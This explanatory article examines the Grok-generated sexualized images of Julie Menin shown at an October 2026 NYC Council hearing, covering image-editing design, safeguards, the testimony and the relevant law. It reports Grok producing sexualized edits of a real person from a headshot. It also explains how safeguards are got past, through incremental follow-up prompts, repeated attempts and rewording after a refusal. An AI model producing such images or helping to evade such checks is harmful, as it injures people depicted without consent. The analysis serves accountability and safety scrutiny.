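# The sexualized Grok images of Julie Menin shown at the New York City Council hearing of October 2026

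## How Grok edits a photograph and where it can refuse

At a New York City Council hearing on 16 October 2026, Speaker Julie Menin confronted an official of SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, with sexualized images of herself. She said Grok had made them from her official Council headshot and a few follow-up prompts. BKReader covered the hearing in *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

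A sexualized image presents a person in a sexual way, whether or not it shows nudity. An explicit image, a narrower category, shows nudity or a sexual act. A follow-up prompt is an instruction to change an image the system has already returned. How much we can learn about Grok from Menin's account depends on how image-editing software works and where its makers can stop a request.

### Grok and the company that makes it

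Grok is an AI chatbot. Users write to it in ordinary language, and it replies with text or an image. Its image feature, Grok Imagine, generates pictures from a description, edits pictures that users supply, and makes short videos.

People can use Grok on X (formerly Twitter), on its own website, Grok.com, and in its own app. On X, a user can address the @grok account in a post or a reply, and the account answers in public. The website and app show the result first to the person who asked for it. The same company runs all three but has restricted them differently. In January 2026, after X had become stricter, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that the website and app could still produce far more explicit images than Grok on X. A test on X is therefore weak evidence of what the app allows, and vice versa.

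Grok Imagine has also offered a "spicy mode" that users can select for racier results. The setting shows that the company treated some sexual material as a legitimate use of its software, but not that it meant users to apply the setting to photographs of real people. Grok Imagine has withheld the option for some kinds of image. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies, alleging that the mode was built to produce nudity (AP, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

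The company names in those suits can be confusing. Musk's firm xAI built Grok, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. In May, Musk announced that xAI would dissolve as a separate company and become SpaceXAI, "the AI products from SpaceX", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that the name formally changed five months after the acquisition.

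On 4 October, Musk told a user on X that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the change to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and said Musk had given no timeline. SpaceXAI was still the usual name at the hearing twelve days later. The newer name was in use by late November, when Virginia and Oregon filed the suits that *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) describes. Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026) calls SpaceX the parent company of X and SpaceXSI. The lawsuits use the full form, "SpaceX Super Intelligence", in company names. All of these names trace back to the business that made Grok as xAI.

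### From one portrait to a new picture

According to xAI's developer documentation, a developer edits a picture with Grok Imagine by sending the source image, either as data or as a public web address, with a description of the change. The developer then receives a new image. Ordinary users do the same through a button and a text box.

The steps in between vary by product, but a common design has two stages. First, a vision-language model (a neural network trained on pictures and text together) converts the photograph and the instruction into one joint representation, a large set of numbers that captures what the photograph shows and what the user wants changed. A second network then generates a picture guided by those numbers. *NullEdit* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in current editors and stresses that it works from a single reference image.

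The software ordinarily generates the whole picture again instead of painting over part of the old file, as a person with a retouching program might. The new face resembles the old one because the joint representation preserved its features. Because the whole picture is regenerated, small details such as an earring or the pattern of a jacket can change between the original and the edit.

The second stage can work in more than one way. A diffusion model begins with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. An autoregressive model builds the picture piece by piece, predicting each small unit, or token, from those before it, much as a chatbot predicts the next fragment of a sentence. heise online's *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok* draws this contrast in explaining Aurora, the model xAI introduced in December 2024. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release*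 (2024) describes Aurora as autoregressive, trained on "billions of examples from the internet", and able to edit pictures that users provide. That description may no longer fit Grok's current software. The company's documentation has since moved to other models, including grok-imagine-image-2.0, which appears in a newer copy of xAI's editing page. The software behind the October images could therefore differ in design from Aurora, though the steps are the same for the person whose portrait is edited.

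Some older editing methods needed fine-tuning, which is further training on pictures of one particular person, before the model could reproduce that person's face. Others required the user to supply a mask marking the region to change. *VETO* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs from unwanted editing, explains that modern editors process text and reference images together and can "reuse" a person without any such training. One clear portrait is enough for both kinds of edit the paper distinguishes: closed-frame edits, which modify the scene in the photograph, and open-frame edits, which put the person into a newly generated scene.

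An official headshot suits this purpose well because it is sharp and evenly lit, the face points at the camera, and a public body has usually put it online at good resolution. It typically ends at the shoulders or chest, so if an instruction calls for a longer view, the model has to generate everything below the frame. It does this using patterns in its training data for how bodies, clothes and rooms tend to look in pictures that fit the instruction.

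The software invents the body in such an image, because the photograph contains no hidden information for it to uncover. People often say that these tools "undress" someone, which describes how the result looks but misrepresents how it is made. The face identifies a real person to anyone who knows it, and the more realistic the rendering, the less reason a viewer has to doubt that the body is real.

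A follow-up prompt repeats the whole process on the last result instead of the original photograph. xAI's documentation calls this "multi-turn editing" and describes it as a way to gradually add details, adjust the style or make corrections to a base image. OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation lists a feature of the same name. On Menin's account, then, the October images came from ordinary use of a documented function, without special access or technical skill.

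Very little of this is unique to Grok. *MIRAGE* (2026) groups it with OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Gemini as systems that let any user upload any image and change it through plain-language requests. All three could technically put the face from a headshot into a different scene. It is more informative to compare which requests they refuse.

### Where the system can stop a request

A safeguard is any part of the system meant to refuse a request or block a forbidden image. Developers can build one into the model itself or apply one to the instruction, the uploaded photograph, the finished image, or the user's account. Most large products combine several.

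Developers can build safeguards into the model by leaving sexual pictures out of the training data or by training it to refuse certain requests. After training, they can also weaken its ability to draw a particular thing, a technique known as concept erasure. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) proposes this technique as a safety layer for image editing. All of these safeguards are limited because a model that can draw people in swimwear for a holiday advertisement can use the same ability to draw a particular person in swimwear.

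Companies have long differed on what to refuse. When Aurora appeared, The Decoder (2024) published a collage, credited to xAI, that compared image generators. In it, Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E refused to make a picture of Elon Musk, while other generators made one. The requested picture was not sexual, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the refusals came from the models or from filters in front of them. Still, two large companies were willing to refuse a picture solely because of who was in it. xAI's announcement listed realistic portraits of humans among Aurora's strengths and did not discuss safeguards. Product announcements often leave safeguards out, so the omission proves little about what xAI had built.

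A check on the user's written instruction runs before the model generates an image. It is fast, takes little computation, and catches people who state plainly what they want. Its weakness is that the meaning of an instruction depends on the photograph. The same request to change the clothes may be harmless for a photograph of a mannequin and abusive for one of a colleague.

A check on the uploaded photograph looks for nudity, violence, or a person who appears to be a child. It could also look for a recognizable real face. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) examined how editing systems in use respond to risky inputs. It distinguished the safety of the uploaded image from the intent of the edit, which may be neutral (cropping, brightness), risk-reducing, or unsafe. By the paper's standard, a well-aligned system should refuse an edit with unsafe intent whatever the image looks like. As its title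 suggests, the paper concluded that these systems respond to text and overlook what is in the picture.

Menin's photograph was an official headshot, so a filter that checks uploads for unsafe content would correctly let it through. Unless the system takes extra care with images that show a real person's face, any refusal has to come from the checks on the instruction or on the result.

Unlike the other checks, a check on the finished image examines what the rules forbid, so it can catch a sexualized picture even if the user phrased the request innocently. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* describes layered safeguards that filter both prompts and outputs. Grok Imagine also checks its output, and has blurred some finished images and videos and labeled them "Moderated". What such a check blocks depends on where the company sets the limit, and one that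 blocks nudity may still allow a picture of someone in underwear.

That setting depends on a written policy, and policies differ. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents a system that first describes what an unsafe image shows and then rejects it for violating a rule. The paper also describes a case where a commercial editor's restrictions got in the way of legitimate research. The researchers had planned to build their test set by using Google's Nano Banana to turn safe images into harmful ones and harmful images into safe ones. They gave up on making the harmful ones because Nano Banana prohibits explicit harmful content. They weren't trying to get around the restriction, and a determined user might have succeeded.

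An output check is fairly simple when a company forbids all explicit images, because it only has to detect nudity or sexual acts. A company that permits some sexual material, as "spicy mode" did, must also determine whether the person in the picture is real. That is much harder for software, since a good synthetic face and a photographed one may look alike. Offering an adult setting therefore makes it harder to protect real people, even if the company sincerely wants to.

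Unlike these checks, account limits restrict who may use a function or how often. X tried them first when sexualized images spread on the platform in early January 2026. According to the article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, it initially reserved image alteration for paying users and only later blocked edited images of real people in revealing clothing. Requiring payment makes users easier to trace and reduces casual misuse, but it doesn't change the images that paying users receive.

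Age settings also limit accounts, but they depend on the filters behind them. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Grok produced a range of harmful content even with its "Kids Mode" on.

Caps on the number of attempts are useful because no filter catches everything and generators return a different picture each time. If a check stops 95 percent of forbidden images and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one image gets through in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. These figures are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, but a filter that stops most single attempts can still be likely to fail at least once over many.

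How xAI divides refusals among these points is harder to establish. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, for both paying and non-paying users. These measures could be a filter on instructions, a filter on outputs, a change to the model, or some combination. The announcement also refers to the Grok account, which is only one of the places where people use Grok.

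### Why several small changes are harder to judge than one request

Most of these checks assess one request at a time. If a user asks outright for a forbidden picture, a check has a good chance of catching it because the requested change to the photograph is large. If the user gets to the same picture through a series of follow-up prompts, each request makes only part of that change. For example, a check that scored every change from 0 to 10 and blocked anything at 6 or above would allow three successive changes with a score of 3 each, although together they amount to a 9.

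Lowering the threshold would catch more of these sequences but also block more legitimate edits. Tailors, theater designers and people who dislike the shirt they wore to a wedding all have good reasons to alter clothing in a photograph. A company that wants to keep its customers will watch closely how often it blocks such edits. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* counts these blocks as failures and measures them as safe over-refusal, the rate at which a system blocks benign edits, whether by refusing or by returning an error.

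Repeated editing also changes the system's input. The system first edits a photograph of a real person, then edits pictures it generated itself. A rule about "images of real people" therefore has to cover every picture in the series that shows the person's face, even though only the first is a photograph. If checks are weaker on pictures than on words, a series that has already moved partway toward the forbidden result can continue with bland instructions.

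Developers can address this by having the system keep the original photograph and compare every new result with it, instead of with the previous step. The system can also check the conversation as a whole, or ignore the history and assess each finished image as if it came from a single blunt request. The last approach is probably the sturdiest, because the number of steps then makes no difference. All three options take computing time and wrongly block some pictures, but they can be built with existing technology.

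### The consent problem

Even if everything described so far worked perfectly, the system would ordinarily have no way to determine whether the user is the person in the photograph or has that person's permission, because it receives only a file and a sentence. Menin presumably agreed to the use of her portrait in her own demonstration, but a stranger could have downloaded the same headshot from a public page and submitted the same input. Her agreement therefore doesn't make the demonstration less relevant to other people, unless the software could recognize whose account was being used.

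*Editing on the Generative Manifold* recommends that portrait editing which preserves identity require explicit consent from identifiable people. It also recommends that systems let both public figures and private individuals opt out, and suppress specific identities on request. These recommendations are sensible, but it's hard to see how a mass-market product would carry them out. A company might confirm consent by asking for a live selfie that matches the upload, but then people couldn't brighten a picture of their late grandmother. To honor opt-outs, it would need to store the faces of people who opted out and compare every upload against them. Suppressing named identities is more practical for a senator than for a schoolteacher the system has no record of.

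A simpler approach is to refuse a whole class of edits no matter who asks, as the January 2026 restriction on X did. The system then doesn't have to work out who has consented. Adults can't get revealing edits of their own photographs either, but that seems a modest loss next to the harm such edits do to people who haven't consented. The system still has to determine whether the picture shows a real person.

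A test from the same month as the hearing shows how unreliable that judgment can be. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that the Guardian asked chatbots to remove the headscarf from a picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok complied. Gemini first refused on the ground that it could not alter a real person's appearance without consent, then made the change after the Guardian reworded the request. The picture was AI-generated and did not show a real person. The test used only one picture, and removing a headscarf, however offensive to the woman concerned, isn't the same as sexualizing her, so the result can't be used to estimate how often chatbots would make the kind of edit that Menin showed. It does show that a commercial product can refuse an edit on grounds of consent, and that rewording the request may be enough to get past the refusal.

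Because the companies can't verify consent, some researchers have tried to give the owner of a photograph a way to protect it. The usual method makes changes to the file that are too faint to see but cause an AI editor to fail. Huang and colleagues try to make the editor return a natural image close to the original, without the requested change. In tests on two open editors and two collections of face photographs, the score for how well the output followed the instruction was on average 0.813 lower with their method than with the best earlier defense. *VETO* protects a picture before anyone knows what edit a stranger will attempt, and its test set covers 300 benign and harmful scenarios.

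*MIRAGE* argues that protections tuned to one open model and one instruction do not transfer reliably to others, and that outsiders don't know the design of commercial systems such as Grok. It proposes instead to alter a harmless portrait so that the company's moderation filter mistakenly rejects it. This would also block the owner's own innocent edits, and it can protect only copies that were treated before publication. A public official's headshot may have been on a government website for years, and every copy already downloaded remains as easy to edit as before.

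## What Menin showed and what SpaceXAI answered

### How the hearing came about

Menin got to question SpaceXAI only after a month of letters and legal threats. Between 15 and 17 September 2026, she wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, asking them to take part in a Council hearing on AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that Meta agreed, while Google and Anthropic declined by the deadline of 25 September. Menin then authorized subpoenas, legal orders to appear and testify, for every company except Meta. On 27 September, Google and OpenAI agreed to come, and Anthropic followed late that night, hours before its subpoena was due. SpaceXAI had not answered, so Menin subpoenaed it on 28 September.

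This was the first time Menin had used the Council's subpoena power, Tissera (2026) noted that day in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*. The subpoena named both Musk and the company's AI unit, but allowed another representative to testify in his place. If nobody came, the Council could ask the New York State Supreme Court to enforce the subpoena. The Council's letter described an investigation into risks to public safety, cybersecurity, economic stability, privacy, consumers and businesses, a range far wider than sexualized images.

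The hearing on 5 October was a Committee of the Whole, a rare sitting for all 51 Council members. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI testified under oath, but SpaceXAI did not attend. Menin called its absence a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the Council planned to go to court, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. By 13 October the company had agreed to send a witness. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026) noted that the company had faced possible court enforcement, and Menin also linked the agreement to that possibility. The company didn't respond to CNBC's request for comment.

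The Council later gave a different order of events, writing in its release of 16 October, listed among New York City Council's *Press Releases*, that it had issued the subpoena after SpaceXAI missed the first hearing. Stan and Tissera had both reported the subpoena a week before that hearing, so the release is wrong on this point unless the Council issued a second one. The discrepancy is minor, but the release is also the main source for what Menin showed.

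### The demonstration

SpaceXAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid to the follow-up hearing before the Council's Committee on Technology. *New York City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety* (Norman-Diamond and Cirrone, 2026) identified her that morning as the company's senior manager of global government affairs. Devin Kim, a former employee, and Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, also testified.

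Menin told Castillo Madrid that she had "created a sexualized image of herself within seconds" using Grok, and asked how the software's "strict controls" had allowed it. The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026) quotes this account from the Council's release. BKReader reports that Menin "demonstrated" during the hearing that Grok could generate such an image within seconds.

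These accounts agree on the central claim, but they are probably not independent. BKReader's article has a staff byline, a photograph from the Council's media unit, and a quotation from Menin that matches the release. It may agree with The Riverdale Press only because both newsrooms worked from the same document.

Press accounts differ on how many images Menin showed. The Riverdale Press mentions one. BKReader first describes "a sexualized image" and then writes that Castillo Madrid did not address "the images". Menin may have shown several results of one request or successive stages of one edit, or the plural may be loose wording. Images from separate requests would be better evidence that Grok regularly complies than stages of a single edit, which would show only that it complied once.

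It is also unclear when Grok made the images. "Created" suggests that Menin arrived with a finished picture, while "demonstrated" could mean that she ran Grok in front of the committee. A live run would be more informative because everyone in the room would have seen any refusals. A recording of the hearing could show which happened, but not how often anyone had tried beforehand.

Read literally, the release means that Menin typed the instructions herself. Neither newspaper mentions an aide or a technical adviser. But politicians often have staff prepare their exhibits, and an aide who had practiced with image generators would not be representative of an ordinary first-time user.

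The official headshot and the follow-up prompts are less well supported than the rest of the story, because neither BKReader nor The Riverdale Press mentions them. Without the headshot detail, the published wording would also fit a request that named Menin but supplied no photograph. A model can generate a well-known person's likeness without a photograph only if its training data included enough pictures of that person, whereas an edit works on anyone whose photograph the user has. The demonstration is therefore relevant to private citizens mainly if Menin started from a photograph.

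The newspapers also don't identify which Grok product Menin used. She could have used Grok on X, the website or the app, with a free or paid account and various settings. The product matters because AI Forensics had found the website and app far more permissive than X. An image made on X would suggest that the restrictions announced in January had failed or lapsed, while one made in the app might only show that the gap AI Forensics described was still open nine months later.

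Last, both newspapers call the result "sexualized" without saying whether it was explicit, and a company may forbid explicit images while allowing milder ones.

### What Castillo Madrid answered

Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team "could look into that specific instance". Neither newspaper reports her explaining how Grok had produced the picture or denying that it had. They also do not make clear whether "strict controls" was the company's phrase or Menin's description of its position.

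Her job may partly explain this, since a government affairs manager deals with legislators and regulators and would not normally know which filter had allowed a particular picture. She also testified that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal, which suggests that she knew little about the company's internal safety disputes. Her failure to contest the image is therefore only weak evidence that SpaceXAI accepted it as genuine. But the subpoena let the company choose its representative, and it could have sent an engineer.

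Her offer could have been quite useful. Online services ordinarily keep some record of what users submit. With the account name and the time, a safety team could probably find the source photograph, the instructions, the refusals and the product involved, which is most of what the public accounts leave out. It might also be able to tell which safeguard failed, or whether the picture broke any rule at all. But Castillo Madrid said only that the team "could" do this, and SpaceXAI appears not to have published any findings.

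### The Council's verdict and the company's later statement

Menin called the testimony "simply unacceptable" and added, "Self-regulation is not enough." She is more critical in Periódico Zócalo's Spanish-language report, *Nueva York reprueba respuestas de SpaceX sobre seguridad de su IA* (2026), which has her describing the company's answers as totally and completely unsatisfactory and not very credible. ABC Color's *Concejo de Nueva York califica de “poco creíbles” las respuestas de SpaceX* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE, puts the charge of low credibility in its headline.

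Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the Committee on Technology, said AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and the risk of rogue AI operations. She used the plural, so her criticism may extend to the companies that testified on 5 October. She said the committee had prepared follow-up letters and would pursue further legislation.

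These are judgments about testimony, and the Council did not present them as a technical finding about Grok. A striking failure by Grok also helped the case for two bills that Council members wanted to pass. One, which Menin was sponsoring, would require an independent party to validate an AI system before any company could sell or use it in New York City. The other, which intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 504* (2026) summarizes, would let elected officials forbid AI systems to depict them. The bills are little reason to suspect that Menin invented the failure, since SpaceXAI could have checked its own records and contradicted her, but they are a reason to expect that she would show the committee an attempt that worked and leave out any earlier refusals.

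The company's next relevant public statement came on 23 November, in response to the Oregon and Virginia lawsuits. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the company, by then called SpaceXSI, as saying that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok. The spokesperson blamed people who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and said the company had tightened its protections after misuse "earlier this year" and designed them to refuse "any request" for explicit images of minors or real people.

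None of this was a reply to Menin, and it is hard to apply to her case. If her picture was sexualized but not explicit, it was not something the spokesperson said the protections should refuse, and if it was explicit, the protections failed. The account of determined abusers defeating the safeguards also fits poorly with a picture made "within seconds", at least if Menin used plain requests. Nobody has published the requests, so SpaceXAI could still argue that she did something more elaborate.

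### What one success can prove

If the picture came from Grok, this one example proves that some version of the software could produce a sexualized image of a real person. It would also refute a claim that the safeguards never fail. It might not refute a claim of "strict controls", because a filter that stops nineteen out of twenty attempts could reasonably count as strict.

How easily Grok produces such images can be measured by its success rate, the share of test attempts that produce one. Calculating that rate requires a count of both failures and successes, which neither BKReader nor The Riverdale Press gives.

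Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for three invented success rates.

| Number of attempts | p = 0.8 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 14% |
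| 10 | over 99% | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | over 99% | 99% | 64% |

If Grok complies with 80 percent of requests, someone who makes three attempts will almost certainly have a picture to show. If it complies with 20 percent, the chance is about even. If it complies with 5 percent, the chance is 14 percent after three attempts and 40 percent after ten.

The table also shows how well one reported success distinguishes a lax Grok (p = 0.8) from a strict one (p = 0.05). If Menin made only one attempt, her success was 16 times as likely with the lax version. With three attempts the ratio falls to about 7, and with twenty it falls to about 1.6, which barely helps to tell the two apart. The number of attempts is probably the most important fact missing from the public accounts for estimating the success rate.

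Even if the first attempt succeeded, the standard calculation for one success in one attempt would rule out only success rates below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The phrase "within seconds" might limit how many attempts could have failed, but the published wording allows two readings. If it covers everything from Menin's first request to the final picture, there was little time for failures. At ten seconds per picture (another invented figure), half a minute leaves room for three attempts. If it refers only to the request that worked, any number of attempts could have come before. At a success rate of 5 percent, a user needs twenty attempts on average, which at ten seconds each takes a little over three minutes.

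The user chooses each follow-up prompt after seeing the last result, so treating these prompts as independent attempts can badly distort the success rate. Suppose three edits are all needed to reach the final image, and each has an 80 percent chance of getting through once the earlier ones have passed. The whole series then succeeds 51 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for three independent attempts where only one has to succeed. If the user can retry each refused edit once, and the retries are independent, the series succeeds about 88 percent of the time. The success rate is best calculated over the whole series, from the original photograph to the point where the user succeeds or gives up.

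Separate series aren't fully independent, either. A filter that rejects certain words will reject them every time, so repeating the same request doesn't help and the formula overstates the chance of success. A user who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. The formula still shows why a success is weak evidence of the success rate when the number of failures is unknown.

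Even if Grok rarely complies, people may not be safe, because someone who wants a sexualized picture of a colleague can keep trying. Menin's picture may therefore be poor evidence that Grok usually complies but still point to a real danger.

She could have made the demonstration much stronger with little extra work by fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting every result. For example, eight successes in ten independent attempts would put the success rate between roughly 44 and 97 percent at 95 percent confidence. That range is wide, but it would rule out the strict Grok in the table. The result would apply only to the photograph, account and instructions she used. To extend it to other people, she would need photographs of other volunteers, since a system might treat a prominent politician differently from someone it has no record of.

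### The objection that Menin consented

SpaceXAI could also object that the picture wronged nobody, because Menin chose to make it. The rule its spokesperson stated in November concerned images made without consent. On this view, Grok gave an adult a picture of herself that she had asked for, which is very different from what the company's critics accuse it of.

That is a fair point about harm but a much weaker defense of the safeguards, since Grok ordinarily cannot tell whether Menin or a stranger uploaded her public headshot.

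The reply depends on two things that the newspaper reports don't settle. Menin must have used a photograph that strangers can get, such as the headshot or most pictures on a public social media page, and the system must have ignored whose account made the request. If Menin was logged in under her own name, SpaceXAI could in principle have matched the name to the face and treated the edit as a self-portrait, though there is no evidence that it did. With Menin's permission, a colleague could test this by repeating the same steps from an unrelated account. If Grok produced the image again, the objection would be much weaker. A single refusal would be harder to interpret because it could be due to chance.

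The objection is weak for explicit images, because the company's spokesperson said its safeguards should refuse "any request" for explicit images of real people, with no exception for users who ask for pictures of themselves.

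## Which images the company and the law forbid

The word "sexualized" doesn't specify how much Menin's picture showed, and whether SpaceXAI's safeguard failed depends on what the company meant it to block. If the filter was meant to block only nudity and it let a swimsuit picture through, it worked as designed, even if the design was poor. The same picture would show a failure if the company had committed to stopping every sexual edit of a real person.

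### The rules for users

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on 2 January 2025, prohibited Grok users from depicting people "in a pornographic manner", violating anyone's privacy or right of publicity (control over the use of one's likeness), or sexualizing children. The policy did not define "pornographic". Few people would apply the word to a bikini picture, so this version did not forbid most non-explicit images of adults unless the company chose to treat them as a breach of privacy.

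The rule had become stricter by late July 2026, when xAI told a Minnesota court that it prohibited users from "nudifying real persons". The version in force at the October hearing, which the company's website now titles SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), took effect on 14 August. It bans undressing or nudifying real people, and altering a real person's likeness to show them in an "intimate or sexual context", so a picture can break the rule without showing any nudity. The company could argue that a bikini on a beach isn't a sexual context, but replacing someone's suit with a bikini probably counts as undressing them.

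The policy applies to consumers, developers and businesses. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* define the consumer service as Grok and the company's other products, with their apps and websites, so the rule seems to apply wherever a person uses Grok.

But the policy applies to users, and the penalty for breaking it is action against their accounts. It doesn't commit the company to making Grok refuse. A picture can therefore break the policy even if no safeguard failed, because the company may never have built one for that kind of picture. The policy lists sexual edits among the ways to violate a person's privacy or right of publicity, so SpaceXAI could say that Menin broke no rule by editing her own likeness. A separate rule against circumventing safeguards prohibits users, including independent researchers, from getting around a refusal unless they belong to an official testing team or have the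 company's written consent.

### What the company undertook to block

When sexualized images spread on X in early January 2026, the platform first warned its users. On 3 January, its safety team blamed people who prompted Grok to make illegal material and said they risked suspension and legal consequences, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to people who paid for certain premium features, according to The New York Times (2026).

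In its pledge of 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from allowing edits of "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Read strictly, those words could refer to photographs of people already wearing bikinis. DW took them to mean that Grok would stop undressing people, and Bloomberg Government that it would stop making sexualized images of real people, which is surely what X wanted readers to understand. The restriction applied worldwide, but only to the Grok account on X. Futurism (2026) noted that people could still make nude images on the website and app a day later.

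X also announced that it and xAI would "geoblock" requests to generate pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothing, refusing them in places where such pictures are illegal. This probably did little for New Yorkers, because New York's main laws on fake intimate images don't forbid bikini pictures.

xAI later made a wider claim in its appeal in the Minnesota case, weeks before the Council hearing. It said that Grok Imagine includes "rigorous protections" against creating nudified or sexualized images of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The claim isn't limited to X or to nudity. If Menin's picture came from Grok Imagine, it is some evidence against the claim, whichever version she used and however much clothing the picture showed. The spokesperson's statement in November was narrower because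 it concerned "explicit" images.

### Federal and New York law

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, applies to "intimate visual depictions", meaning pictures that show an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, a woman's uncovered nipple, or sexual conduct. A bikini covers every body part on that list, so the act does not apply to an ordinary bikini picture, however humiliating it is. An AI-made picture is a "digital forgery" under the act if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one.

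Publishing such a forgery of an adult online is a federal crime if the person did not consent and had not voluntarily exposed in public what the picture shows. The picture must also not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must have intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Threatening to publish one can also be a crime, and stricter provisions protect minors.

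Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an intimate depiction within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which applies to services that mainly provide a forum for users' material. That description fits X much better than an app that returns a picture to the person who requested it.

New York's criminal provision, section 245.15 of the Penal Law, sets nearly the same limit. It is a misdemeanor to intentionally share an image that shows someone's naked genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or shows them in sexual conduct, without their consent and with intent to harm their emotional, financial or physical welfare. A 2023 amendment extended the offense to digitally created or altered images. Intent to harm can be hard to prove, because someone who posts a fake nude of a colleague could say it was a joke. Under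 the federal act, it is enough that the publication caused harm.

Section 52-c of the state's Civil Rights Law also lets people sue anyone who shares digitally made, sexually explicit material showing them, if the sharer knew or should have known that they hadn't consented. They needn't prove intent to harm. The section exempts work of political or newsworthy value, but a picture isn't newsworthy merely because it shows a public figure such as Menin. Like the criminal provision, the section requires nudity or sexual conduct. It also defines the material as part of an "audio visual work", which fits Grok's videos better than still pictures, so a person shown in a still may have to rely on other civil claims.

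The Take It Down Act and both New York sections apply to sharing images, so someone who makes a nude picture of a colleague in Grok's app and keeps it violates none of them. On X, the distinction between making and sharing nearly disappears, because the Grok account publishes the picture in a public reply. Courts would have to decide whether the user, the company or both published it.

### Minnesota's ban on the software

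Minnesota instead regulates the companies that offer nudification software. Texas and California had already passed laws against operators of such services, but Minnesota was the first state to ban the technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*.

Minnesota's ban, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them. This means altering or generating a picture of an identifiable person to show an intimate part that the original did not show. The ban covers only results realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to that individual. It exempts software that takes substantial technical or artistic skill to use. The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000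 for each unlawful access, download or use. People depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

A company can break this law even if nobody shares the picture, the person shown agreed to it, and the company didn't know what its user was doing. The law also covers much more than nudity. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) defines "intimate parts" to include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, whether or not clothing covers them. A typical headshot shows little or nothing of these, so almost any realistic swimsuit picture made from one would fall under the law. Read literally, the law might also cover a picture made from the same headshot that shows the person in running shorts.

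xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. If a law targets speech for its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A law that regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally faces an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. It must serve a substantial interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

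xAI says the ban targets pictures for what they show. Minnesota replies that it regulates a function of a tool, and that a tool with which other people make pictures is not itself speech. The state also says that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because the company already forbids them to do what the law forbids. These positions appear in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), where xAI's side comes in an opponent's summary.

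One of xAI's objections is that the law covers pictures without nudity. The state replies that the law doesn't cover a picture of a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo, but does cover a picture of a fully clothed person whom the software puts into one. This is a good argument about dignity, but it weakens the state's legal position because the precedents the state relies on concern child sexual abuse material, obscenity and the sharing of private sexual images, and a swimsuit picture of an adult isn't obviously any of these.

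The state's argument is weaker on satire. xAI gives the example of an image that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. The state says the realism requirement fully exempts satire, but also says a satirist could make the image in a program such as Photoshop. If the exemption covered the image, the satirist wouldn't need Photoshop. An image can also be satirical because the situation is absurd, while viewers still believe the bare chest is real.

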